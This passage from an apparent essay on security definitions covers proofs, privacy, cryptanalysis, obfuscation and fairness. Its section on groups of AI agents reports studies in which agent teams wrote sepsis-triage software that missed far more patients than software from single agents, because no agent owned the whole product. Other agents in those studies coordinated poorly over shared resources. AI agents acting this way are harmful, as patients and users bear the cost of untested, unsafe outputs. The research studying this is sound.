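The axiom also rules out a plausible relaxation of differential privacy, which requires the usual limit to hold for all but a few unlikely outputs. Kifer and Lin give an example with two neighbouring databases and a limit of e^ε = 2:

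| Output | Probability from first database | Probability from second database |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

Only C and D break the limit, and each database produces one of them 1 percent of the time. Suppose someone relabels both B and D as E. E also breaks the limit, because its probability is 0.10 under the first database and 0.21 under the second. The second database now produces such an output 21 percent of the time. Merging two labels reveals nothing new, so this relaxed definition is a poor measure of privacy.

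The two axioms can rule out a bad definition, but satisfying them doesn't make a definition good, because one that allowed every mechanism would satisfy both. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi go further in *Differential Privacy from Axioms*, with four other axioms. Privacy must not depend on the order of the records or the labels of the values. A private algorithm must not reveal nearly the whole dataset. Privacy loss must grow more slowly than the number of releases, as it does in advanced composition. Finally, using more data must allow a proportionate improvement in privacy. They prove that any algorithm that is private under a measure satisfying all four axioms has a differentially private counterpart that can do the same statistical tasks.

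This supports differential privacy better than the restatements of its own definition do, because the axioms never mention ε or neighbouring databases. But the counterpart may need much more data, perhaps the square of the original amount, so a task that needed 10,000 records could need 100 million. The third axiom also assumes one of differential privacy's main attractions. Someone willing to accept losses that grow in proportion to the number of releases could still choose one of the weaker definitions that allow them.

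### Groups of AI agents

Composition also matters for AI safety because people increasingly use groups of AI models. Two studies from late 2026 compared groups of agents with single agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

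With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software written by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. A small gap on this task did not predict a small gap on the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

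The main reason seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the finished product. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent range. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

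The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each worked for a different person, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30 percent when they could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

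More communication did not always help. In a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them. Strict booking instructions raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent serving everyone. When agents placed group orders, requiring them to read all their messages before checking out worked better than putting one agent in charge. Paliskara and colleagues found no remedy that worked in every setting.

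A group's results can also depend on whether its agents make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to share a resource to complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's instructions included a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and varied between agents in others. Taken across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of instructions. With a model called Sol, the agents requested the resource almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, while none of the groups with a common number did. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference.

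### What a theorem about agents would have to state

These experiments don't refute any composition theorem, because the single agents had average scores rather than guarantees. It would also be unfair to reject a definition of safety for one agent just because it fails for groups. The first definition of zero-knowledge failed when protocols were repeated, and cryptographers repaired it. But if a company deploys agents in groups, it is fair to test any claim that the whole system is safe by how the agents behave together.

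A composition theorem would have to define a property of one agent and limit how often the agent may violate it. It would also have to specify how the agents may be connected, what else they may encounter, and how the limit changes as their number grows. For some properties this is simple. Suppose each of nine agents, whatever messages it receives, has at most a one in a thousand chance of sending patient records outside a hospital. The chance that at least one of them does so is then at most nine in a thousand, even if they tend to fail together. The condition "whatever messages it receives" serves the same purpose as Canetti's environment. It is difficult to meet, and testing an agent alone does not show that it holds.

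Other harms come from how the agents' outputs combine, rather than from any one agent's violation. Several harmless answers can add up to dangerous information, and eight parts of a program can each meet their specifications while the whole program misses patients with sepsis. A theorem about such harms would need a rule for deriving the safety of the whole from the properties of the parts. Appointing a safety lead partly avoids this problem, because the team's safety then depends mainly on one agent. That agent would still need a guarantee that held no matter what the other eight agents gave it.

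## What can a security proof miss?

A security theorem applies to a protocol's written description, which can differ from the version that people use and attackers target. Since 2004, Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have published cases where this difference mattered. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they write that "provable security" is an oxymoron if "proof" has its usual mathematical meaning. They want cryptographers to keep using proofs but would rather call them arguments, because people are more likely to question an argument than a theorem. They describe four places where a proof can fail: the description of the protocol, the definition of security, the assumptions and the proof itself.

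### When the real protocol is slightly different

Bluetooth connects nearby devices such as phones and headphones. By 2019 manufacturers were shipping about one Bluetooth product a year for every two people on Earth. Two devices have to agree on a secret key before they can encrypt anything, which they do in a step called pairing. One of the main methods uses an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + cx + d modulo a large prime. There is a formula for adding two points on the curve to get a third. The devices, Alice and Bob, start with a public point P:

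1. Alice picks a secret number a, adds together a copies of P, and sends the result, A = aP.
2. Bob picks a secret number b and sends B = bP.
3. Alice computes aB and Bob computes bA. Both equal abP, and its x-coordinate is the shared key.

An eavesdropper can't feasibly work out a or b from A and B, but an intruder who can alter messages might replace these points. The devices therefore also exchange random numbers, and each computes a six-digit code by hashing those numbers with the x-coordinates of A and B. The owner checks that both screens show the same code and presses a button.

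In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this method. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Their intruder changes both y-coordinates to 0 and leaves the x-coordinates alone, so the codes still match. The negative of a point (x, y) is (x, −y), so a point with y = 0 is its own negative, and adding up any even number of copies of it gives the curve's equivalent of zero. Alice's and Bob's secret numbers are each even half the time. With probability 25 percent, both are even and both devices end up with the key 0, which the intruder also knows.

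The altered points lie on other curves, whose equations have a different constant d. The addition formula doesn't use d, so the devices compute with these points as usual. A device that checked whether each point satisfied the correct curve's equation would have rejected them.

Lindell had proved his theorem for a slightly different protocol. He treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements can be added but have no coordinates, so in his version the code depended on all of A and B. If an intruder changed a y-coordinate in that version, the codes would differ 999,999 times in a million and the owner would notice. Koblitz and Menezes had already warned against proofs that ignore the structure of real groups, because attackers can use it.

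Zcash's first zero-knowledge proofs had a similar problem. The designers of the underlying proof system had modified Pinocchio to make it more efficient, and relied mainly on Pinocchio's security proof instead of writing a new one. The modified scheme's set-up published some encoded values that honest provers didn't need. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, realized that a dishonest prover could use them to bypass a consistency check. The prover could then turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, and so create money from nothing, even if all six participants had destroyed their shares of the secret. The company kept the flaw quiet, fixed it in that October's upgrade and announced it in February 2019. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

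Differential privacy software has also departed from its proofs. The proof for Laplace noise assumes that the noise can be any real number, but a computer can store only certain numbers. Suppose a program could add only noise that was a multiple of 0.3. A true count of 100 might then become 100.3 or 100.6, while a true count of 101 might become 100.4 or 100.7. Anyone who saw 100.6 would know that the count was not 101, and no value of epsilon allows that. The gaps in real software are much smaller, and only some outputs reveal the true count. But in 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that all four publicly available general-purpose systems had this weakness and that a few queries were enough to exploit it. The 2020 census avoided it by using noise that was always a whole number.

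### Attackers the definition left out

A side channel is anything an attacker can observe about a device besides its intended output, such as how long a computation takes, how much power it uses or what error messages the device sends. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, shows how hard it is for a definition to cover every side channel. Early versions attached a tag to each message to detect tampering, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted the result.

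In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that attaching a tag and then encrypting was secure, and told readers that current implementations were safe. He left the padding out of his model. Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues sent altered ciphertexts to a server and timed its responses to tell whether it had rejected the padding or the tag, which revealed parts of the message. In TLS 1.1, from 2006, a server that found bad padding continued as though there were none. It then had slightly more data to process, but the delay seemed too short to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved this version secure as long as the server never revealed why it had rejected a message. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan attacked it by measuring that delay. The latest version of TLS, from 2018, no longer allows this kind of encryption.

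Krawczyk's theorem and the 2011 theorem were both correct, but each had a condition that real servers did not meet. Some theorists have tried to cover every side channel by proving that a scheme stays secure if, for example, half the bits of its key leak. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could know that no attack will reveal more than half, since that depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker can get. They think formal models of side channels are hopeless and that engineers have to deal with the channels one by one. Even this is difficult, because a fix for one leak can open another. Adding dummy steps to a computation can hide which bits of a key are 0, but an attacker who causes a fault during a dummy step will see that the result is unchanged and learn that the bit is 0.

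A definition can also become inadequate when people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition for digital signatures dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. Suppose an online lottery asks players to sign their numbers. Alice wins, but before she claims the prize, Bob creates his own key under which her signature is also valid, and uses it to claim the prize. He hasn't forged anything, so the definition doesn't rule this out.

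In one scheme that meets the definition, the public key consists of numbers n and t, and s is a valid signature on a message with hash h if sʰ leaves remainder t when divided by n. Bob can pick any other number n′, compute the remainder t′ when sʰ is divided by n′, and publish n′ and t′ as his key, so s is also valid under his key. In 2015 researchers found that an attack of this type on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any website. The designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

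### Assumptions that turn out to be false

Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers increasingly rely on new problems that hardly anyone has studied. One proposed scheme was supposed to offer 128 bits of security, but other researchers recovered its keys in a few seconds. Researchers also have little incentive to study such problems, because solving one may undermine the proof without breaking the scheme, and the designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

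They are less worried about random oracles. In 2019 they could say that the only protocols known to be secure with a random oracle but insecure with real hash functions were contrived. That changed in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard type of short proof that a program ran correctly. In Fiat and Shamir's method, the questions that test a proof come from a hash function. A program can't predict the output of a random oracle, but it can compute a real hash function, so the three researchers built a program that works out which question will come up and produces a false result that passes it. They could also turn any program into one that does the same job but lets a cheat "prove" any output. The attack doesn't work on an arbitrary program someone else has written, but users now have to check how a program is written as well as what it computes.

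Most public-key encryption that predates the newer standards relies on the difficulty of factoring or related problems. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve these problems efficiently. No existing machine is powerful enough, but an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if one is built.

Some of the proposed replacements have failed against ordinary computers. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. In 2022 researchers broke it in about an hour on a standard PC, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). SIKE's public keys revealed where the secret map sent certain points, and the attack used this information. Finding a map without it is still hard as far as anyone knows, so SIKE had relied on an easier problem than the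 one it was known for. The signature scheme Rainbow, a NIST finalist, was also broken in 2022, by an attack that takes 53 hours on a laptop at the lowest security level, according to *Beyond LWE* (2026).

Even a long record of surviving attacks offers limited assurance. McEliece encryption, which relies on error-correcting codes, had lasted nearly fifty years when, in August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack estimated to need less computation than the thresholds NIST had set. The lowest estimates in *Beyond LWE* range from about 2⁸⁹ to 2¹²⁸ operations for one run of the main calculation. These estimates depend on assumptions tested only on small keys.

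### What AI has found so far

AI models have also broken a cryptographic assumption with much less human help. HAWK was a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Experts had studied it for over two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about 100,000 dollars, as The Decoder reported. The attack uses a symmetry that nobody had noticed in HAWK's lattice. It recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for analysts, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the process, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026). The same model made an attack on a version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still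 impractical.

Other AI results have refuted famous assumptions without affecting deployed encryption. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published refutations of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. The second held that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes time that grows roughly as n³. The new exponent is 2.9995.

No deployed encryption depends on either hypothesis. Both problems were already solvable in polynomial time, whereas encryption needs problems that become infeasible for attackers while staying easy for users. The new algorithm would also save little time. Even for 3SUM with 2⁶⁴ numbers, far more than any computer could store, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save only about 3.5 percent of the running time, assuming no extra overhead.

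The exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI's model refuted the same month, is closer to cryptography. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of clauses, each a condition on three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is still far from efficient, so it doesn't show that P = NP. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, the algorithm is just an exhaustive search.

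Researchers have already used the refutation to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers, though CIRG describes the attacks as only slightly faster than exponential. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives algorithms for the kind of lattice problem that underlies ML-KEM. Their running time has an exponent proportional to n/ln ln n. At n = 768, the dimension for ML-KEM's middle security level, ln ln n is only about 1.9, and the formula leaves out a constant factor in the exponent, so it doesn't show that the attack is any faster at that size.

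*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the quantum attack on module lattices, though far from practical, has made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term security of NIST's lattice standards. The company still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG recommends continuing to adopt them, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different problems. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, based on different mathematics.

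Some older cryptography may be at more immediate risk. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses that their models had found in some of it. The next day, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack the cryptography in privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

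AI Frontiers argues that public-key encryption is especially exposed to AI because it relies on a few highly structured problems and because attacks are easy to check, which helps in training models to find more. This seems right, but AI could also strengthen the evidence for assumptions it fails to break. Anthropic reported finding no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on mainstream cryptography that uses unstructured lattices. It also found results that support the theory behind those systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure, and has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent.

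### Mistakes in the proof

A proof can also be wrong. Mihir Bellare and colleagues proposed a way to check many RSA signatures at once. The verifier multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to the public exponent e, and checks that the result equals the product of the messages' hashes modulo n. Suppose e = 3 and Alice has signed a message with hash h, so her signature s satisfies s³ = h. An attacker wants to add a message with hash g that Alice never signed. He replaces s with gs and adds three copies of the unsigned message, each with the signature 1. The signatures now multiply to gs, whose cube is g³h, and the hashes also multiply to g³h, so the check succeeds. The error in the proof was an unstated assumption that all the messages were different.

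Such errors can last for years. The proof for OAEP, the padding method in version 2.0 of the RSA standard, had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. After it was found, other researchers soon produced a valid proof for OAEP's use with RSA. Rogaway published the encryption scheme OCB2 in 2004, the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009, and practical attacks appeared in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important flawed proofs, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame pressure to publish, tight reviewing deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

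A correct proof can also guarantee too little to be useful. Suppose a reduction shows that anyone who forges a signature with probability p can solve a hard problem with probability p/q, where q is the number of hashes the forger computes. If nobody with the forger's resources can solve the problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, then a forger who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With 2⁸⁰ hashes, this bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Cryptographers call such a reduction loose. The scheme may still be secure, but the proof doesn't show it unless the designers use larger keys.

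A proof about a single user can be similarly loose when millions of people use a scheme. Suppose four billion people, about 2³², encrypt the same standard greeting with different 128-bit keys. An attacker can encrypt the greeting with guessed keys and compare each result with all the ciphertexts at once. Finding at least one person's key this way takes about 2⁹⁶ guesses, instead of the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed to find a particular person's.

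### Should cryptographers rely on proofs?

*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) replied to an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, calling their claims "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary. Oded Goldreich, who helped extend zero-knowledge proofs to every NP statement, argued that cryptography needs rigorous analysis more than any other field because attackers do things that designers don't expect. An informal argument relies on the designer's intuition, which can miss attacks that an attacker would think of.

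Goldreich also answered the objection that if proofs need assumptions anyway, designers might as well assume that the scheme is secure. He replied that a simple assumption is easier to judge than a complicated one. For example, most people would guess that zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems can't exist, but they do if one-way functions exist, which is much easier to believe. He sees mistakes in proofs as a reason to be more careful with rigorous analysis, not to abandon it.

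This is a good defence of proofs as a research method, but it doesn't tell an engineer how far to trust a particular proof. Goldreich accepts that applying theory takes judgement. Koblitz and Menezes reply to arguments like his that nobody can call formal proofs essential and then treat errors in them as unimportant. But their examples don't show that cryptographers would do better without proofs, since informal scrutiny also missed the Bluetooth flaw for years.

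Koblitz and Menezes themselves stated a middle position in 2019. A proof rules out certain kinds of attack, so analysts can concentrate on the other kinds and on the assumptions. They added, following Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, that a proof also helps attackers avoid wasting effort on the attacks it rules out.

A recent experiment fits this view. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and reviewed their findings. Eight schemes failed at the stated settings or did not do what their designers claimed, including a voting protocol meant to prevent people from proving how they voted. Some schemes exposed a mathematical relation they were supposed to hide, and others used a different probability distribution from the one their designers claimed. None of the failures came from solving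 the underlying hard problem. The agents found no attack on three other schemes, but those schemes' guarantees were narrower than a casual reader might think.

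## Why did these definitions succeed where other formal ones did not?

A proof is worth little if it relies on a bad definition, and a mathematically exact definition can still be bad. Semantic security, zero-knowledge and differential privacy each led to a large field of research and to schemes that people use. Other definitions were just as formal, and some had theorems and official backing. But some could be met by systems that protected nothing, some were impossible to meet, and some left the hardest question open.

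### A secure system that hides nothing

In the 1970s Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula defined security for military computers that hold files at several levels of secrecy. Their model describes the state of the computer at each moment, including who has which files open, what permissions they hold, and the security level of every user and file. A state is secure if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody is reading a file classified above their clearance.
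- No program is reading a file at one level while writing to a file at a lower level, unless it is specially trusted.
- Everyone has permission for the files they have open.

In Bell and LaPadula's model, a system is secure if all its states are secure. Their Basic Security Theorem states that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the conditions for a secure state. Some people cited the theorem as a reason to trust computers built on the model.

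McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed in 1985 that the theorem was no reason to trust the model's definition of security. McLean reversed the second condition so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the Washington Post), then proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The theorem establishes only that a property, even a harmful one, will always hold if it holds at the start and every step preserves it.

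McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then described a computer called System Z that meets the definition and protects nothing. Suppose a clerk with no clearance asks to read a top-secret file. System Z moves every user and file to the lowest security level, adds the clerk's permission to the table, and opens the file. The new state meets the definition because, with everything at the lowest level, the clerk's clearance is as high as the file's classification and no program can be writing to a lower level than it reads from. McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states could work. This mattered in practice because the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for trusted computers all but required designers who formally verified a system to use a model of this type.

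Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model was an abstraction, like Newton's model of the solar system, and was never presented as covering every aspect of security. Anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule that security levels never change, which the 1973 version had included. McLean had already answered that the 1976 version did not contain this rule, and that a computer that never allowed such changes would be impractical. Bell also described a case where System Z's behaviour would be desirable. Soldiers at the front who were about to be captured might want their computer to overwrite all its files and then mark them unclassified.

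Bell's example shows that lowering every level is sometimes right, but it also supports McLean's criticism. Bell noted that the overwriting would not be visible in the model. The soldiers' computer therefore looks the same in the model as one that declassifies its secrets without erasing them.

McLean's own repair restricted how the state could change as well as which states were allowed. He admitted that this was still not enough, because a program could read a secret, close the file, move to a lower level, and write out what it had kept in memory. He suggested that there might be several concepts of security with only a family resemblance, and that researchers should define each for its own application. Cryptographers did much the same when they defined encryption, signatures and proofs separately.

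A formula can fail even more completely if every function satisfies it. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (Lipton, 2010) describes a talk that Gerry Popek gave to a study group at the RAND Corporation in 1976. Popek's team planned to spend two years proving that an operating system could not leak data. He wrote a formula on the blackboard and said the system would be secure if a certain function, defined by thousands of lines of its code, satisfied it. Richard Lipton, who later found the leak in mental poker, asked whether Popek would like a proof that day. Lipton then proved that every function satisfies the formula, so satisfying it would not show that the operating system was secure. Popek replied that his team would have to find another formula.

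### The natural definition that nobody can meet

Other definitions fail because they demand too much. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they still work but nobody can understand them. A company could use one to sell software without revealing how it works. The natural definition, called virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that an efficient attacker can compute nothing more from the rewritten program than someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs.

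In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of their paper, begins with two programs. Program C contains a random 100-bit password and a random 100-bit reply. It outputs the reply if given the password, and zeros otherwise. Program D contains the same password and reply, but takes another program as input. D runs that program on the password and outputs 1 if it gives the right reply, and 0 otherwise.

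Obfuscated programs must still work, so anyone who has both C and D can run D with C as its input and get a 1, however thoroughly the two are scrambled. If C were replaced by a program that always outputs zeros, D would output 0. Someone who can only query the programs has no copy of C to give to D, so they can't tell these cases apart without guessing a 100-bit string. Having the code therefore lets someone learn a fact that they couldn't learn from queries. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program, proving that no obfuscator can meet the definition, even for one program at a time.

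These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating many useful programs. But Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes that meet the standard security definitions and still can't be obfuscated. Anyone given any program that encrypts with the secret key can recover the key. They took this as evidence that the black-box idea itself was the problem, rather than the details of their definition.

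Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. They saw only "very slight" hope of achieving this efficiently, and thought it would be of limited use because it guarantees nothing directly about programs that behave differently.

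It turned out to be very useful. For example, it can be combined with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches 100 random bits into 200 that look random, to make public-key encryption:

1. The receiver picks a secret seed s and publishes G(s).
2. To encrypt a bit, the sender writes a program that applies G to its input, outputs the bit if the result matches the published string, and otherwise outputs nothing. The sender obfuscates this program and sends it.
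3. The receiver runs the program on s and gets the bit.

An attacker can't tell G(s) from a random 200-bit string. If the published string were random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, and the program would output nothing on any input. The programs for 0 and 1 would then behave identically, so their obfuscated versions would be indistinguishable. The ciphertext therefore hides the bit, even though the two real programs behave differently.

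Few researchers worked on general obfuscation until 2013, when Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a way to build indistinguishability obfuscators and showed how to use them for functional encryption. Many more applications followed. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction based on long-studied assumptions. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) calls this construction a landmark.

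That construction is not secure against quantum computers. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) says the main open question is whether a quantum-safe version exists, and notes that many of the assumptions behind existing candidates have been broken. Obfuscation is also far from practical, so the definition has succeeded in theory but not yet in use. One early implementation turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 plan of a team trying to make obfuscation practical, still lists handling 64-bit inputs as a goal.

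### Fairness has too many definitions

Algorithmic fairness has plenty of formal definitions, but they conflict. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Each side was using a plausible definition of fairness.

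A small example shows why a tool may be unable to meet both. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20 percent of the 50 who won't reoffend. In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5 percent of the 80 who won't. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that these conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

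Even a single criterion can allow plainly unfair behaviour. An employer required to hire the same share of male and female applicants could choose the best-qualified men and pick the women at random.

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. If the distance between two loan applicants is 0.1, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This closely resembles differential privacy, which requires similar outputs from databases that differ in one person's data, a condition anyone can check. But for loans, someone has to decide how similar a rich applicant with good grades is to a poor one with slightly worse grades, and that is usually what people disagree about. Dwork and her colleagues acknowledged that finding the right measure of similarity was one of the hardest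 parts of their approach, and no generally accepted measure exists for most decisions.

Individual fairness can also fail under composition, as Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in 2018. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to men and women, while a furniture shop bids more to reach women than men. If a website shows the advertisement with the higher bid, women may see fewer job advertisements even though the employer treated everyone alike.

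### Testing the explanations

These cases let us test several explanations for why the three definitions succeeded. The table lists the clearest examples for each, including k-anonymity, which hides each record among several others, and Dalenius's goal that statistics should reveal nothing new about anyone.

| Possible explanation | True of the three successes? | Failures that lacked it | Failures that had it |
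|---|---|---|---|
| It constrains the process, not one output or state | Yes | Bell–LaPadula, k-anonymity | Black-box obfuscation, individual fairness |
| It assumes little about what attackers know | Yes, though zero-knowledge only after revision | k-anonymity | Dalenius's goal |
| It excludes obviously bad schemes | Yes, if epsilon is small | Bell–LaPadula, Popek's formula, k-anonymity, equal hiring rates | Dalenius's goal, black-box obfuscation |
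| A construction met it at once | Yes | Dalenius's goal, black-box obfuscation | Bell–LaPadula, k-anonymity |
| It survives composition | Zero-knowledge only partly | k-anonymity, individual fairness | Bell–LaPadula, from one step to the next |
| People needed it | Yes | None | All |

Demand explains the least, because people wanted all of these definitions, including the ones that failed. Composition is also a weak explanation. Zero-knowledge succeeded even though its original version could fail when repeated. Bell and LaPadula's guarantee holds over any number of steps, but it still permits the insecure System Z.

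These definitions succeeded partly because they constrain the process that produces an output, not just the output itself. Rogaway points out that Blum, Micali and Yao made progress on randomness by treating it as a property of a probability distribution instead of a single string. The same change would have helped with k-anonymity and Bell–LaPadula, which count a table as anonymous or a state as secure regardless of how it came about. But this can't be the whole explanation, because black-box obfuscation also constrains the process and is impossible to achieve.

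The cases best support the view that these definitions succeeded because they excluded bad schemes and had constructions that met them. Bell–LaPadula, Popek's formula and k-anonymity were too weak to exclude bad schemes, while Dalenius's goal and black-box obfuscation were too strong for any useful scheme to meet. Individual fairness can't be judged until someone supplies the measure of similarity. Indistinguishability obfuscation is especially informative because its definition stayed the same, yet it attracted little interest for twelve years and then a great deal once there was a candidate construction. Its history also suggests that the construction can come years after the definition. The paper that gave the candidate construction also showed that the definition was useful, which may have mattered as much.

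This explanation is close to saying that good definitions are those that let in good schemes and keep out bad ones, and it doesn't explain how anyone managed to write them. Rogaway helps here by describing a common pattern, in which a definition allows whatever nobody can avoid and rules out anything else significant. Semantic security allows an attacker to learn the length of a message, and zero-knowledge allows the verifier to learn that the statement is true. Differential privacy allows anything an attacker could have learned without Ann's data, plus a limited amount more.

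Dalenius's goal failed because useful statistics teach people about the world, and therefore sometimes about Ann. Black-box obfuscation failed because someone who has a program can give it to another program as input. Researchers fixed both problems by comparing two databases that differ in one person's data, or two programs that behave identically, instead of requiring that an attacker learn nothing new. Fairness has no accepted comparison, because people don't agree on which differences in treatment to allow.

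Convenience may also have helped. *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) argues that a definition has to be easy to use in proofs as well as correct. With the two-message game, for example, a proof of semantic security doesn't have to deal with every property of the message, every distribution of messages and every possible success rate. But Bell and LaPadula's definition was also easy to use in proofs, so convenience can't be the main explanation.

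### Judging a new definition

Rogaway thinks definitions are best judged in retrospect, by how much interesting work they have led to. He also expects first versions to contain mistakes. In 1995 he and Mihir Bellare published a definition of security for protocols that give two computers a shared key. Charles Rackoff soon found it too weak for some uses of the key, because the adversary had to stop as soon as it asked for the key it was trying to identify. Letting the adversary continue fixed the problem, so an early flaw is not enough reason to abandon a definition.

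Judging by use has its own problems, because the answer can change over time. In 1983 Bell–LaPadula would have looked like a success, because military prototypes and government criteria were based on it. Indistinguishability obfuscation would have looked like a dead end in 2012. Rogaway's test partly allows for this because it includes how interesting the work is as well as how much of it there is, but interest is also hard to judge early on.

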